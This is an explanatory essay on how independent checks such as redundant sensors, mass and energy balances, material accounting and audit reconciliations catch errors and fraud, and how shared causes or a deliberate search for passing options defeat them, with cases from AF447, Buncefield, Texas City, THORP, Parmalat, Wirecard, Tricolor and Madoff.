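On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It measured its airspeed with three pitot probes, heated tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals blocked all three at nearly the same time. The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent and disconnected the autopilot, but they had no good airspeed to use instead. The probes cleared within about a minute. By then the pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic.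 All 228 people on board died.

European regulators responded by requiring airlines whose A330s and A340s had the same make of probe to replace at least two of the three on each aircraft with another maker's. That reduced the risk of icing, but the new probes were still open tubes exposed to the same weather. In the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which together keep the speed within safe limits without relying on any pitot probe.

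The A330 also had working angle-of-attack vanes, a different kind of sensor from the airspeed probes, and these triggered a stall warning that sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the software made the vanes depend on the probes. It ignored the vanes whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, on the assumption that such a reading was invalid in flight. In the deep stall, the measured speed dropped below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilots later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading rose and the warning came back.

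The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but its MCAS software, which could push the nose down automatically, used only one of them on any given flight. In two fatal crashes, MCAS acted on false readings from one vane while the other vane was working. On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta in October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

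Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from the two vanes and switch itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. European regulators pressed for a third source, since a disagreement between two vanes doesn't show which one is wrong. Boeing's answer is a "synthetic" angle that software computes from other flight data. If those data are sound, this protects better than a third vane would against what happened to flight 888T.

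In December 2022 the US Congress made the change compulsory. New MAX aircraft must have it starting one year after the FAA certifies the largest model, the 737-10, and every MAX in service must have it within three years of that certification. At the start of 2026 the FAA had not certified the 737-10, so neither period had begun.

### Two unlike devices at Buncefield

Different kinds of instruments can also fail together because of how people look after them. Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had a gauge that tracked the fuel level and a separate switch that was supposed to stop the inflow if the level rose too high. The two devices worked on different principles, and the switch was there in case the gauge failed.

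Early on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into the tank, so the control-room screen showed a steady level. The tank had several high-level alarms, but they all took their reading from the gauge, so none sounded. The switch did not work either. Petrol poured over the top for more than 20 minutes before the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days.

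British regulators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Staff and contractors had freed it each time without fixing the fault. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but nobody had fitted the padlock. The people who installed and ran the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. The same contractor had installed the switch and worked on the gauge.

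Tank 912 was designed with a gauge and a separate safety switch, the kind of diversity an engineer would recommend. But a site that keeps using a gauge that repeatedly sticks is also more likely to leave a safety switch disabled, and the switch on Tank 912 may have been useless for months.

### What unlike channels commonly share

Before treating two channels as independent, an engineer can trace each one from the physical state to the final decision and look for points where they meet. The usual meeting points are these:

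- Environment: heat, ice, vibration, dirt or flooding can reach every instrument in the same room or on the same fuselage, whoever made it.
- Power: one failing supply can stop several instruments or shift their readings together. Preckshot looks for separate supplies, as well as physical distance, electrical isolation and shielding, before treating a fault as contained.
- Specification: separate teams can faithfully build the same wrong or ambiguous requirement. In the 2026 repeat of the missile experiment, the specification left open which of two angles to compare, and this mattered once the computer rounded them.
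- Calibration: using a different technician for each channel helps only if they don't all rely on the same reference instrument or manual.
- Maintenance: one contractor, one procedure or one day's cleaning can disable devices that have no parts in common. Staggering the work gives people a chance to find a mistake before they repeat it on the next channel.
- Combining logic: every channel passes through the voter, alarm threshold or display that turns readings into action. A fault there can discard a correct reading, and adding more sensors upstream will not repair it.

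## What do mass and energy balances catch that single instruments miss?

A second sensor checks a reading by measuring the same thing again, so anything the two sensors share can mislead both. A balance instead checks a reading against measurements of other things. Matter doesn't vanish, so whatever flows into a vessel must either flow out again or stay inside:

inflow − outflow = change in the amount inside

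Mass and energy are both conserved, so an engineer with a meter on every pipe and a level gauge on the vessel can check each instrument against the rest. If the readings don't balance, at least one is wrong, or something is entering or leaving by an unmeasured route.

### Reconciling readings that disagree

Suppose a vessel has one inlet and two outlets, and the amount inside stays constant. The inlet meter reads 100 tonnes an hour and the outlet meters read 60 and 45, so outflow seems to exceed inflow by 5 tonnes an hour. Each meter has a standard error of 1 tonne an hour, the typical size of its random error.

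Random errors alone would cause some imbalance. The variances of independent errors add, so the imbalance has a standard error of √3, or about 1.73. A gap of 5 is 2.9 times that, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about four times in a thousand.

Data reconciliation finds the flows that satisfy the balance exactly while changing the readings as little as possible. The usual method is least squares, which divides each change by the meter's standard error and minimises the sum of the squares. If all three meters have the same standard error, each reading changes by a third of the gap, so the inflow rises to 101.67 and the outflows fall to 58.33 and 43.33.

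For a whole plant, engineers write the readings as a vector y and the balances as a matrix A, with one row per balance. If the matrix Σ holds the variances of the errors, the reconciled flows are

y − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ay

In the example, A is the row (1, −1, −1), Ay is −5 and AΣAᵀ is 3. The formula adjusts the readings of less accurate meters more. If the inlet meter had a standard error of 2, its reading would rise by 3.33 and the others would each fall by 0.83. The gap would then be only 2.0 standard errors, so the result depends on how well the engineer knows each meter's accuracy.

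When the errors are random, reconciliation makes the readings more accurate, cutting each meter's standard error from 1 to 0.82 in the original example. It works badly when one meter has a large fault, which engineers call a gross error. Suppose the true inflow is 105 and the inlet meter reads 5 low. Reconciliation corrects only a third of that error and moves each of the two accurate outflow readings 1.67 away from its true value. Engineers therefore try to find gross errors before they rely on reconciled values.

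### Finding the faulty meter

One balance can reveal a gross error but not where it is. The same gap would appear if the inlet meter read 5 tonnes an hour low, if either outlet meter read 5 high, or if a forgotten pipe brought in 5. A common test divides each meter's adjustment by the standard error that the adjustment would have if all the errors were random. All three meters score 2.9, so the test gives no reason to suspect one more than another.

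A second balance can help identify the faulty meter. Suppose the first outlet feeds another vessel, whose own outlet meters read 35 and 20. The second vessel then seems to receive 60 and release 55. Both gaps disappear if the first outlet actually carries 55, and no other single faulty meter would explain both.

| Meter | Reading | Score with one balance | Score with both balances |
|---|---|---|---|
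| Inlet | 100 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| First outlet | 60 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Second outlet | 45 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Second vessel's two outlets | 35 and 20 | – | 2.0 each |

The balances can identify a fault in the first outlet meter because that meter appears in both. The inlet and second outlet meters appear only in the first balance, so a fault in one would look like a fault in the other.

Small faults are hard to detect even with good meters. If the engineer accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the single balance raises an alarm only when the gap reaches 3.4 tonnes an hour. A meter that has drifted by 2 tonnes an hour would trigger the alarm about one time in five.

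An energy balance can check flow meters against thermometers. Suppose 10 kg of hot water a second cools from 80 °C to 60 °C in a heat exchanger, releasing about 840 kW. If 8 kg of cold water a second enters at 15 °C and takes up all that heat, it should leave at 40 °C. If the outlet thermometer shows 35 °C, one of the six readings is wrong or heat is escaping through the casing. A mass balance could not have tested either flow meter, because each stream has only one.

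### The balance that nobody calculated at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed during start-up. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Operators often filled the tower above that span because too little liquid could damage the furnace.

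The transmitter was badly calibrated, and its reading fell as the tower filled. Its high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, but operators expected that during a start-up. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, and the operator at the control board took this as confirmation that the level had dropped. The tower also had a sight glass for checking the level by eye, but it had been unusable for several years.

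| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Comparing the flow readings would have revealed the problem. At 10:10 a.m., pumps were sending 20,000 barrels a day into the tower, and the outflow meter read 4,100. That reading was false too, since the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. But even someone who trusted it would have found that about 660 barrels an hour were building up in the unit. At that rate, nearly 1,900 barrels would have collected by 12:59 p.m., when liquid began to flow out. The outflow meter's error was only about a quarter of the gap between the two readings, too small to hide the buildup.

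The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate a balance. The start-up procedure neither required the operator to calculate one nor included instructions for doing so. The operator was also responsible for two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes a similar failing in the 1994 explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, where the control system did not calculate a balance and the operators did not know how to. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the balance.

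After the Texas City explosion, investigators used a material balance to work out that the night shift had filled the tower to 13 feet, well above the transmitter's range. The day shift could have used the same kind of calculation to see that the tower was filling up.

A mass balance alone would have been less help in the last few minutes. By 1:04 p.m. more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it, but the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated. Ten minutes later it spilled over the top. The operators would have needed to track the heat going into the tower, as well as the flow of liquid, to foresee the overflow.

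### How much plutonium can go missing unnoticed?

Plants that handle nuclear material run balances to show that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons. The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines the quantity they look for as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. Over an accounting period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

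The starting stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the stock that should be there, which staff compare with the stock they measure. If a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 60 kg left. If staff measure only 57 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

That doesn't prove that anyone took 3 kg, because every term contains some measurement error. If 800 kg passes through the plant in a year and the balance has a standard error of 1% of that, the standard error is 8 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. If the plant sets its alarm so that measurement error alone triggers it in one year out of 20, a loss of 8 kg would trigger it only about one time in four. The loss would have to reach about 26 kg for a 95% chance of detection.

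More frequent balances make a sudden loss easier to detect. If the error stays at 1% of throughput, a monthly balance has a standard error of 0.67 kg, and a loss of 8 kg in one month is 12 times that. But someone who removed the same 8 kg evenly over the year would take only 0.67 kg a month, which is one standard error.

Adding up the 12 monthly results can help detect a slow loss. If the monthly errors are independent, the total has a standard error of about 2.3 kg. But if the 1% error comes from a single badly calibrated scale, the monthly errors are all in the same direction and the standard error for the year is still 8 kg.

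### The leak at THORP

Material accounting exposed a large leak at THORP, a plant at Sellafield in north-west England that dissolved spent nuclear fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes the accounting. Staff used records from the reactors to calculate how much uranium and plutonium the incoming fuel should contain. After dissolving the fuel, they weighed the solution in a tank and analysed samples of it. They called the gap between the calculated and measured amounts the shipper-receiver difference.

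The tank hung from load cells in the roof of a sealed, steel-lined room so that it could be weighed accurately. The jets that mixed its contents made it sway. From 1996, operators ran the jets for longer, and with the tank only partly full, to see whether this would improve the accounting measurements. The extra movement wore out a feed pipe, so the attempt to improve the measurements helped cause the leak.

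The pipe had begun to leak by August 2004 and broke completely in January 2005. By 20 April, when someone first looked, 83,000 litres of solution had collected on the floor of the cell. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the solution contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The plutonium alone was 20 times the IAEA's significant quantity. None of the solution left the cell, and nobody was hurt.

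Under the plant's safety case, staff were supposed to detect such a leak within days. A gauge measured the liquid in the sump, the low point where a leak would collect. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports more than 100 spurious alarms from this gauge between July 2004 and March 2005. The gauge still read normal when the camera showed the pool. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres when staff reset the gauge.

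The second channel was laboratory analysis of samples from the sumps, which were supposed to be clean. A sample taken on 28 August 2004 contained about 50 grams of uranium per litre. The laboratory's computer link was down, so staff faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the management system until after the leak was discovered. Two later samples also contained uranium, and investigators found no evidence that anyone acted on them.

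The accounting took longer but eventually produced evidence that managers could not ignore. The shipper-receiver difference normally stayed within 0.45%. An early figure for the campaign of work that ended on 3 August 2004 was slightly high, at 0.59%. On 17 March 2005, the figure for the next campaign was 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but staff thought the complicated calculation must contain a mistake, and the plant kept running. The final figures for the first and third campaigns, which arrived on 13 and 14 April, were 3.9% and 9%.

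Managers then asked for a camera inspection. On 18 April, before the camera showed the pool, a mass balance gave an estimated loss of about 19 tonnes of uranium in 85 cubic metres of liquid. The volume estimate was only about 2% too high.

Accounting revealed the loss because it relied on reactor records, tank weights and laboratory results, none of which a stuck sump gauge could affect. It would also have shown a loss from any other pipe upstream of the weighing, so nobody had to predict where a leak would start. But the calculations could take more than a month after each campaign. Livens and Bodel point out that the plant's operators did this accounting to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor leaks.

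The result was also ambiguous, like that of the single balance with three meters. A difference of 3% could come from a leak, a theft, a bad weighing or an arithmetic mistake. All the staff whom the operator's board of inquiry interviewed had believed that a leak could not cause losses this large, so they assumed a paperwork error. Someone could have settled the question by comparing the sump samples with the accounts.

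The plant also had the data for a quicker balance. Its control system recorded how much liquid left one tank and how much reached the next. Burrows and colleagues report that these records showed growing discrepancies after the leak. Operators did not routinely check these records, and the discrepancies would have been noticeable only once the leak was large.

### Checking declared emissions against the air

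A balance can also test reports from whole countries. For an industrial gas with no natural source,

emissions = increase in the atmosphere + amount removed from it

CFC-11, a gas once used in foam and refrigeration, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. Old foam still releases some, but sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys the gas over several decades, so its concentration should have been falling steadily.

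Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. From this they estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

Slower removal from the atmosphere could have produced part of the same pattern. The researchers' detailed simulations suggested that the true increase might be as little as half the simple estimate because of changes in the upper atmosphere. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to new emissions in the north. This comparison, like the second vessel's meters, made some explanations less likely.

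Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed the search further in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using measurements from stations downwind of the source, on islands in South Korea and Japan. They estimated that eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase was at least 40–60% of the global rise. Montzka and colleagues later reported that global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

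A similar gap persists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its parties to destroy this by-product as far as they can. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, estimated global emissions from atmospheric measurements. These fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, still about five times the total countries had reported for 2021. The researchers thought sources other than HCFC-22 production could explain only a small part of the gap, though they were very unsure how much.

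A factory that releases HFC-23 can alter its own records, but it can't alter the concentration of the gas thousands of miles away except by changing what it emits. Emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements are therefore largely independent of the declared figures. Their accuracy is still limited by the estimate of how quickly the gas breaks down, and people can't tell from the global total which factory is responsible.

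### False readings that still balance

Some errors leave no trace in a balance, however large they are. Let x be the true flows and e the meters' errors, so that the readings are y = x + e. The true flows satisfy the balance, which means that Ax = 0. The imbalance in the readings is therefore

Ay = Ax + Ae = Ae

Any pattern of errors for which Ae = 0 produces no imbalance. Suppose the vessel with three meters has a true inflow of 100 and true outflows of 55 and 45. If the inlet meter and the first outlet meter both read 10 low, the readings are 90, 45 and 45. These balance, so reconciliation leaves them unchanged. A vessel with true flows of 90, 45 and 45 and accurate meters would produce the same readings, so no calculation on those readings can distinguish the two cases.

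Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, stated this limit as a theorem about electricity networks. Grid operators estimate the condition of the network from many meters at once, using a matrix H that gives the readings each possible condition should produce. They then check the residual, the mismatch between the actual readings and the best fit. If a set of readings passes this check, it still passes after an error of the form Hc is added, for any vector c. The error looks exactly like a real change of c in the condition of the network, so the estimate shifts by c and the residual stays the same.

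Extra meters don't remove this limit, but more readings then have to be wrong in a matching way to hide a fault, which is unlikely if the faults are independent. With a single vessel, one other false reading can hide a fault in the vessel's outlet meter. If that outlet feeds a second vessel with its own meters, at least two other readings must be false to hide the same fault.

A mass balance can miss a calibration error that all the meters share. If every flow meter in the plant reads 3% low, every mass balance still closes. A separately calibrated scale on one of the tanks could expose the error, as long as nobody adjusts the scale to agree with the meters.

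A balance also stops working as a check if someone fills in a missing reading by subtraction. If the inlet meter reads 100, one outlet meter reads 60 and the other outlet has no meter, an engineer can enter 40 for the unmetered outlet, and the figures will add up whether or not the two meters are right. Someone who wants a false reading to pass can choose the other figures in the same way.

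## How does accounting reconciliation expose false records, and when does it fail?

An accountant's ledger also has to balance, though by convention rather than by a law of nature. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction twice for the same amount, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. If a shop sells a $500 table on credit, the clerk debits $500 to receivables, the account for money customers owe, and credits $500 to sales.

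Comparing total debits with total credits catches errors that affect only one side. If a clerk enters $500 under receivables but $50 under sales, the totals differ by $450 and someone looks for the mistake. But if the clerk enters $500 in both accounts for a sale that never happened, the ledger still balances because both entries are wrong by the same amount.

Larger false entries balance as easily as smaller ones. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit claimed that insiders had made up a $620 million sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to Cuba, Courthouse News reported.

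An invented sale is harder to conceal than to record, because no customer pays for it. After a few months, people start to ask about the overdue debt. The bookkeeper can answer them by recording a false payment, which moves the $500 from receivables to cash at the bank. The ledger still balances, but it includes money that does not appear in the bank's records. Comparing the ledger with the bank's records can therefore expose a fraud that checking the ledger alone would not reveal.

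### Matching the books to the bank

Reconciliation means comparing records that must agree and explaining or correcting every difference. Suppose a company's cash records show $18,400 on 30 June and its bank statement shows $18,730. Some difference is normal because the company and the bank record the same payment on different days.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance on the bank statement | $18,730 |
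| Outstanding cheque, which the company has sent but the supplier has not cashed | −$2,100 |
| Deposit in transit, which the company paid in on 30 June and the bank credited on 1 July | +$1,500 |
| Balance that the company's records should show | $18,130 |
| Balance that they do show | $18,400 |
| Unexplained difference | $270 |

At first the bank seemed to hold $330 more than the company expected. After the adjustments for timing, it holds $270 less.

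If a firm's books show $270 more than its bank statement, a clerk may have recorded a $630 cheque as $360. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, as 270 is, so an accountant would look for this mistake first. But a cashier who recorded $270 of takings and pocketed the cash would leave the same gap. The accountant can find out which happened by checking the bank's record of each cheque it paid.

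A dishonest cashier who also prepares the reconciliation can hide the gap by listing the deposit in transit as $1,770. The July statement will show that only $1,500 arrived, so a careful reviewer traces each timing difference to the next statement. The reviewer also needs to get that statement from the bank, because the cashier may be able to alter it too.

### Three documents from three people

Companies use a similar comparison, called a three-way match, before they pay suppliers. A clerk compares the purchase order, the warehouse's record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. If a company orders 200 valves at $40 each, the warehouse should have recorded 200 valves and the invoice should charge for 200 at $40 each.

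| Document | Who writes it | Valves | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | 200 | $40 | $8,000 |
| Goods receipt | Warehouse | 180 | – | – |
| Invoice | Supplier | 200 | $42 | $8,400 |

The company owes for 180 valves at $40, or $7,200, so the invoice is $1,200 too high. Finding both errors requires comparing the invoice with both the order and the goods receipt, because only the order shows the agreed price and only the receipt shows how many valves arrived.

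The match works because different people produce the documents from different information. If the warehouse clerk copies "200" from the order without opening the boxes, the company has three documents but only two sources. Some companies hide the ordered quantity from the warehouse so that the clerk has to count.

Segregation of duties usually means that the person who authorises a transaction should not also record it or handle the money or goods. Someone who can do all three can set up a fake supplier, order from it, sign for goods that never came and approve the invoice, and every document will match. The leak tests at Three Mile Island had no such separation, because the same operating staff ran the test and chose which results to keep.

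When duties are divided, the same fraud requires several people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or report it. This protection depends on their freedom to refuse. A chief executive who can give orders to the buyer, the warehouse and the accounts department can undo the separation, even if their duties remain formally divided.

Matching also creates false alarms, because freight charges and rounding cause small discrepancies. Companies therefore often approve an invoice if it is within, say, 2% of the expected amount. A supplier who discovers the limit can overcharge by 1.9% every time without triggering an alarm, which adds up to $95,000 a year on $5 million of purchases.

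### Why the route of a confirmation matters

An auditor can write to a company's bank or to a customer and ask what their own records show. Auditors call this external confirmation. A bank with no stake in the company's accounts is a good source, but the auditor can trust its answer only as far as they can trust the way it was delivered.

Parmalat's books showed €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York, in the name of a Cayman Islands subsidiary called Bonlat. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bonlat's auditors certified its 2002 accounts on the basis of a letter confirming that the bank held these assets. The account did not exist, and the letter was a forgery. The auditors had reportedly sent their request for confirmation through Parmalat's own post, so insiders could intercept it and write the reply themselves.

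Bank of America told Parmalat that it did not hold the money and that the document was not authentic, as Just Food reported on the day the shortfall became public. Parmalat admitted that its audited accounts had overstated its assets by at least €3.95 billion, according to the complaint the SEC (2003) filed that month. The auditors had chosen a suitable outside source in the bank, but the reply they relied on did not come from the bank.

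Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 over €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in accounts managed by a trustee. The money had supposedly been held at a bank in Singapore, then moved by a new trustee to two banks in the Philippines. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank directly about the balances. When EY contacted the Philippine banks, both replied that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

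A file containing a trustee's letter, a bank statement and a screenshot provides no more evidence than a single document if one person can fabricate all three. Their errors are then perfectly correlated, so the formula for the effective number of thermometers gives n/(1 + (n − 1)) = 1 for any number of documents n.

### The current American rule

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its current rule on confirming items with outside parties, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose which items to confirm, send the requests directly to the outside party and receive the replies directly. If a reply goes to anyone else, the auditor must ask the outside party to resend it to the auditor.

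The rule lists signs that someone may have intercepted a message, such as a reply that comes from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to, or that lacks a signature or any trace of the original request. Auditors and banks can use an electronic service to carry their messages, but only after the auditor has examined its safeguards. The auditor must not use a service whose safeguards the audited company could override, perhaps because the company owns part of it.

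The main addition is a requirement, reported by The Accountant, that auditors confirm cash held by third parties or obtain equally reliable evidence by looking directly at the third party's records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. The standard kept the requirement to confirm receivables. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB's inspectors had continued to find problems with confirmations, and some enforcement cases involved auditors who had lost control of the process.

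The standard also no longer lets auditors rely solely on negative confirmations, which ask the outside party to reply only if it disagrees. Silence counts as agreement, so a letter that nobody opened has the same effect as one that an accountant checked carefully and found correct.

Even a genuine reply may be careless. A customer asked by letter whether it owes $48,200 can tick "yes" without looking anything up. The PCAOB notes that a blank form, which asks the customer to fill in the balance, may produce more reliable evidence. But customers tend to return fewer blank forms because they take more work to complete.

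Receivables are still an exception when experience suggests that customers won't answer. The auditor can then use outside documents that the company supplies, such as shipping papers or signed contracts. Somebody else created these documents, but they have passed through the company's hands, as the confirming letters did at Parmalat and Wirecard.

### Collateral that several lenders think they hold

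A lender can check its own records thoroughly and still miss a fraud that shows up only when lenders compare records. Tricolor, a Texas used-car dealer that lent customers the money to buy its cars, borrowed from banks and investors using those loans as collateral. If Tricolor failed to repay a lender, that lender could claim the car loans pledged to it. The lender loses that protection if the company has pledged the same loans to someone else.

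Suppose a company has $10 million of car loans and pledges all of them to each of two banks, which each lend it $8 million. Each bank receives a list of loans worth $10 million, checks that the total covers what it lent and finds nothing wrong. But together the banks have lent $16 million against $10 million of collateral. They could discover this by comparing the cars' identification numbers, but competing lenders have little reason to show each other their lists.

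Tricolor filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025) that the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral while holding only about $1.4 billion. Prosecutors say that executives pledged the same loans more than once and altered the data on nearly worthless loans to make them look acceptable. As a result, Tricolor owed its largest lenders more than $900 million when it filed for bankruptcy.

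In a secretly recorded call in August 2025, Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, allegedly discussed how to explain discrepancies that lenders had noticed. Chu worried that a visiting auditor might say "pull this up on your screen," which he said "would be a problem." The auditor would still have been relying on Tricolor's own system, but staff would have had much less opportunity to edit the data than they had with a file prepared for a lender.

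Chu has pleaded not guilty, and the case is unresolved. The company's former finance chief and a finance executive pleaded guilty in December 2025, and the former chief operating officer did so in June 2026. Defence lawyers argue that the case depends on witnesses whose guilty pleas include destroying records, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026). By then the judge had scheduled the trial for 19 October 2026 and told the lawyers to keep 1 February 2027 free in case of a delay.

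In August the judge refused to dismiss the main charge, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, Law360 reported in *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*. The SEC also filed a civil suit that month. Its *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026) alleges that Tricolor told investors no one else had a claim on the loans, when Chu and the two finance executives knew the company had pledged many of them twice or soon would.

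Prosecutors have brought the same main charge against Patrick James, founder of the car-parts maker First Brands, which also failed in 2025 amid allegations of double pledging. On 24 August 2026 a bankruptcy judge rejected the company's plan to repay creditors by suing insiders, as Knauth reported in *Judge rejects First Brands’ plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits* (2026). The judge sent First Brands into liquidation instead.

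### Comparing claimed trades with the size of the market

Outsiders who can't see a company's records can sometimes test its claims against public facts. Bernard Madoff ran an investment business in New York that reported steady gains almost every month for years. He said it bought shares in large American companies and protected them with put options on the S&P 100, an index of such companies. These options pay out when the index falls.

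Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm in Boston, found Madoff's returns implausible and began warning the SEC in 2000. In a 2005 memorandum, he estimated that Madoff was managing at least $20 billion and argued that there weren't enough index options to protect that much. The index then stood at about 570, and each contract covered 100 times its level, or about $57,000 of shares, so protecting $20 billion would have taken about 350,000 contracts.

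Madoff could say that the options came from private deals with banks, which would not appear in the exchange's figures. But a bank that sold so much protection would normally have offset its risk by trading in public markets, and trading on that scale would have been hard to miss. The size of the options market didn't prove fraud by itself, but it gave investigators a specific claim to check with someone other than Madoff.

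Few outsiders had records to check against Madoff's, because his firm claimed to place the trades and hold the securities, and it wrote the customers' statements. Its auditor was a practice with one active accountant. The Depository Trust Company, which holds shares electronically for American brokers, did have relevant records. SEC staff asked Madoff for his firm's account number there in 2006, and he later told the SEC's inspector general that he had expected a call to the depository to expose the fraud within days. The inspector general found that the staff never verified the trading with any independent third party. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when customers asked for more money than Madoff had and he confessed.

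The same kind of comparison would have raised doubts about the alleged powdered-milk sale to Cuba. A kilogram of milk powder makes roughly eight litres of milk, so the 300,000 tonnes in this single order would make about 2.4 billion litres, or more than 200 litres for each of the country's 11 million people.

### Does revenue grow faster than the business?

*Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) tested a more routine version of this check. A company that really sells more usually needs more staff, floor space or factories, but invented sales require none of them. The paper subtracted the average growth in such measures from revenue growth. If revenue rises 40% while staff numbers rise 5% and floor space 15%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

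Researchers compared 50 companies that had fraudulently inflated their revenue with 50 competitors with no known fraud. The average gap was about 30 points for the fraudulent companies and 11 for the others. The gap remained a useful predictor of fraud after they allowed for other known warning signs. They found a similar pattern in a larger sample, where they used only the number of employees.

A difference in averages doesn't make the gap a reliable test for fraud. Honest companies also had a positive gap on average, because a business can increase revenue by raising prices, hiring contractors or using its existing buildings more fully. Fraud is also far rarer in practice than in a sample where half the companies committed it. If 20 out of 1,000 companies inflate their revenue, and a certain size of gap flags 60% of those and 25% of the rest, the check flags 12 fraudulent companies and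 245 honest ones. Only about one flagged company in 21 is then fraudulent. A flag could still help an auditor decide where to look more closely, but it would be too weak to justify accusing a company.

The sample included only frauds that the authorities had caught. Executives who expanded their premises to match their invented sales, or who also exaggerated the figures for their premises, may have escaped detection and so been left out of the study. The check also misses frauds that don't alter reported revenue, such as pledging the same loan twice.

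Many of the staff and floor-space figures come from the company's own annual report. They are harder to fake than another invoice, because employees and visitors can see whether a factory exists, but the company still produces them. An auditor gets a more independent check by asking the tax office how many people are on the payroll, or the landlord how much space the company rents, and receiving the answer directly. Because independence depends on who makes a record and who delivers it, one answer from the landlord can be better evidence than any number of matching documents from the finance department.

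## What happens when one party works to satisfy every measurement at once?

The calculation for leak detectors depends on nobody choosing where a pipe leaks. But someone who needs false accounts or a dirty engine to pass inspection can try one option after another and submit only those that pass. Channels that rarely fail together by accident may then easily fail together.

### Searching for an option that passes

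Suppose a supplier wants to sell a factory a cheap paint that peels within a year. The factory runs three tests, which jointly miss 0.1% of bad paints, the same rate as the three independent leak detectors. A supplier who sends in one bad recipe at random has one chance in a thousand. But a supplier who can run the same tests privately can try N bad recipes first and send in one that passes. The chance of finding at least one is

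1 − 0.999^N

| Bad recipes tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

These illustrative figures assume that every bad recipe has a 0.1% chance of passing, regardless of how the others did, and that the supplier sees every result. Real recipes resemble each other, so a hundred variants of one failed paint may all fail for the same reason, which slows the search. But a supplier who learns from near misses will usually succeed sooner than one who picks recipes at random.

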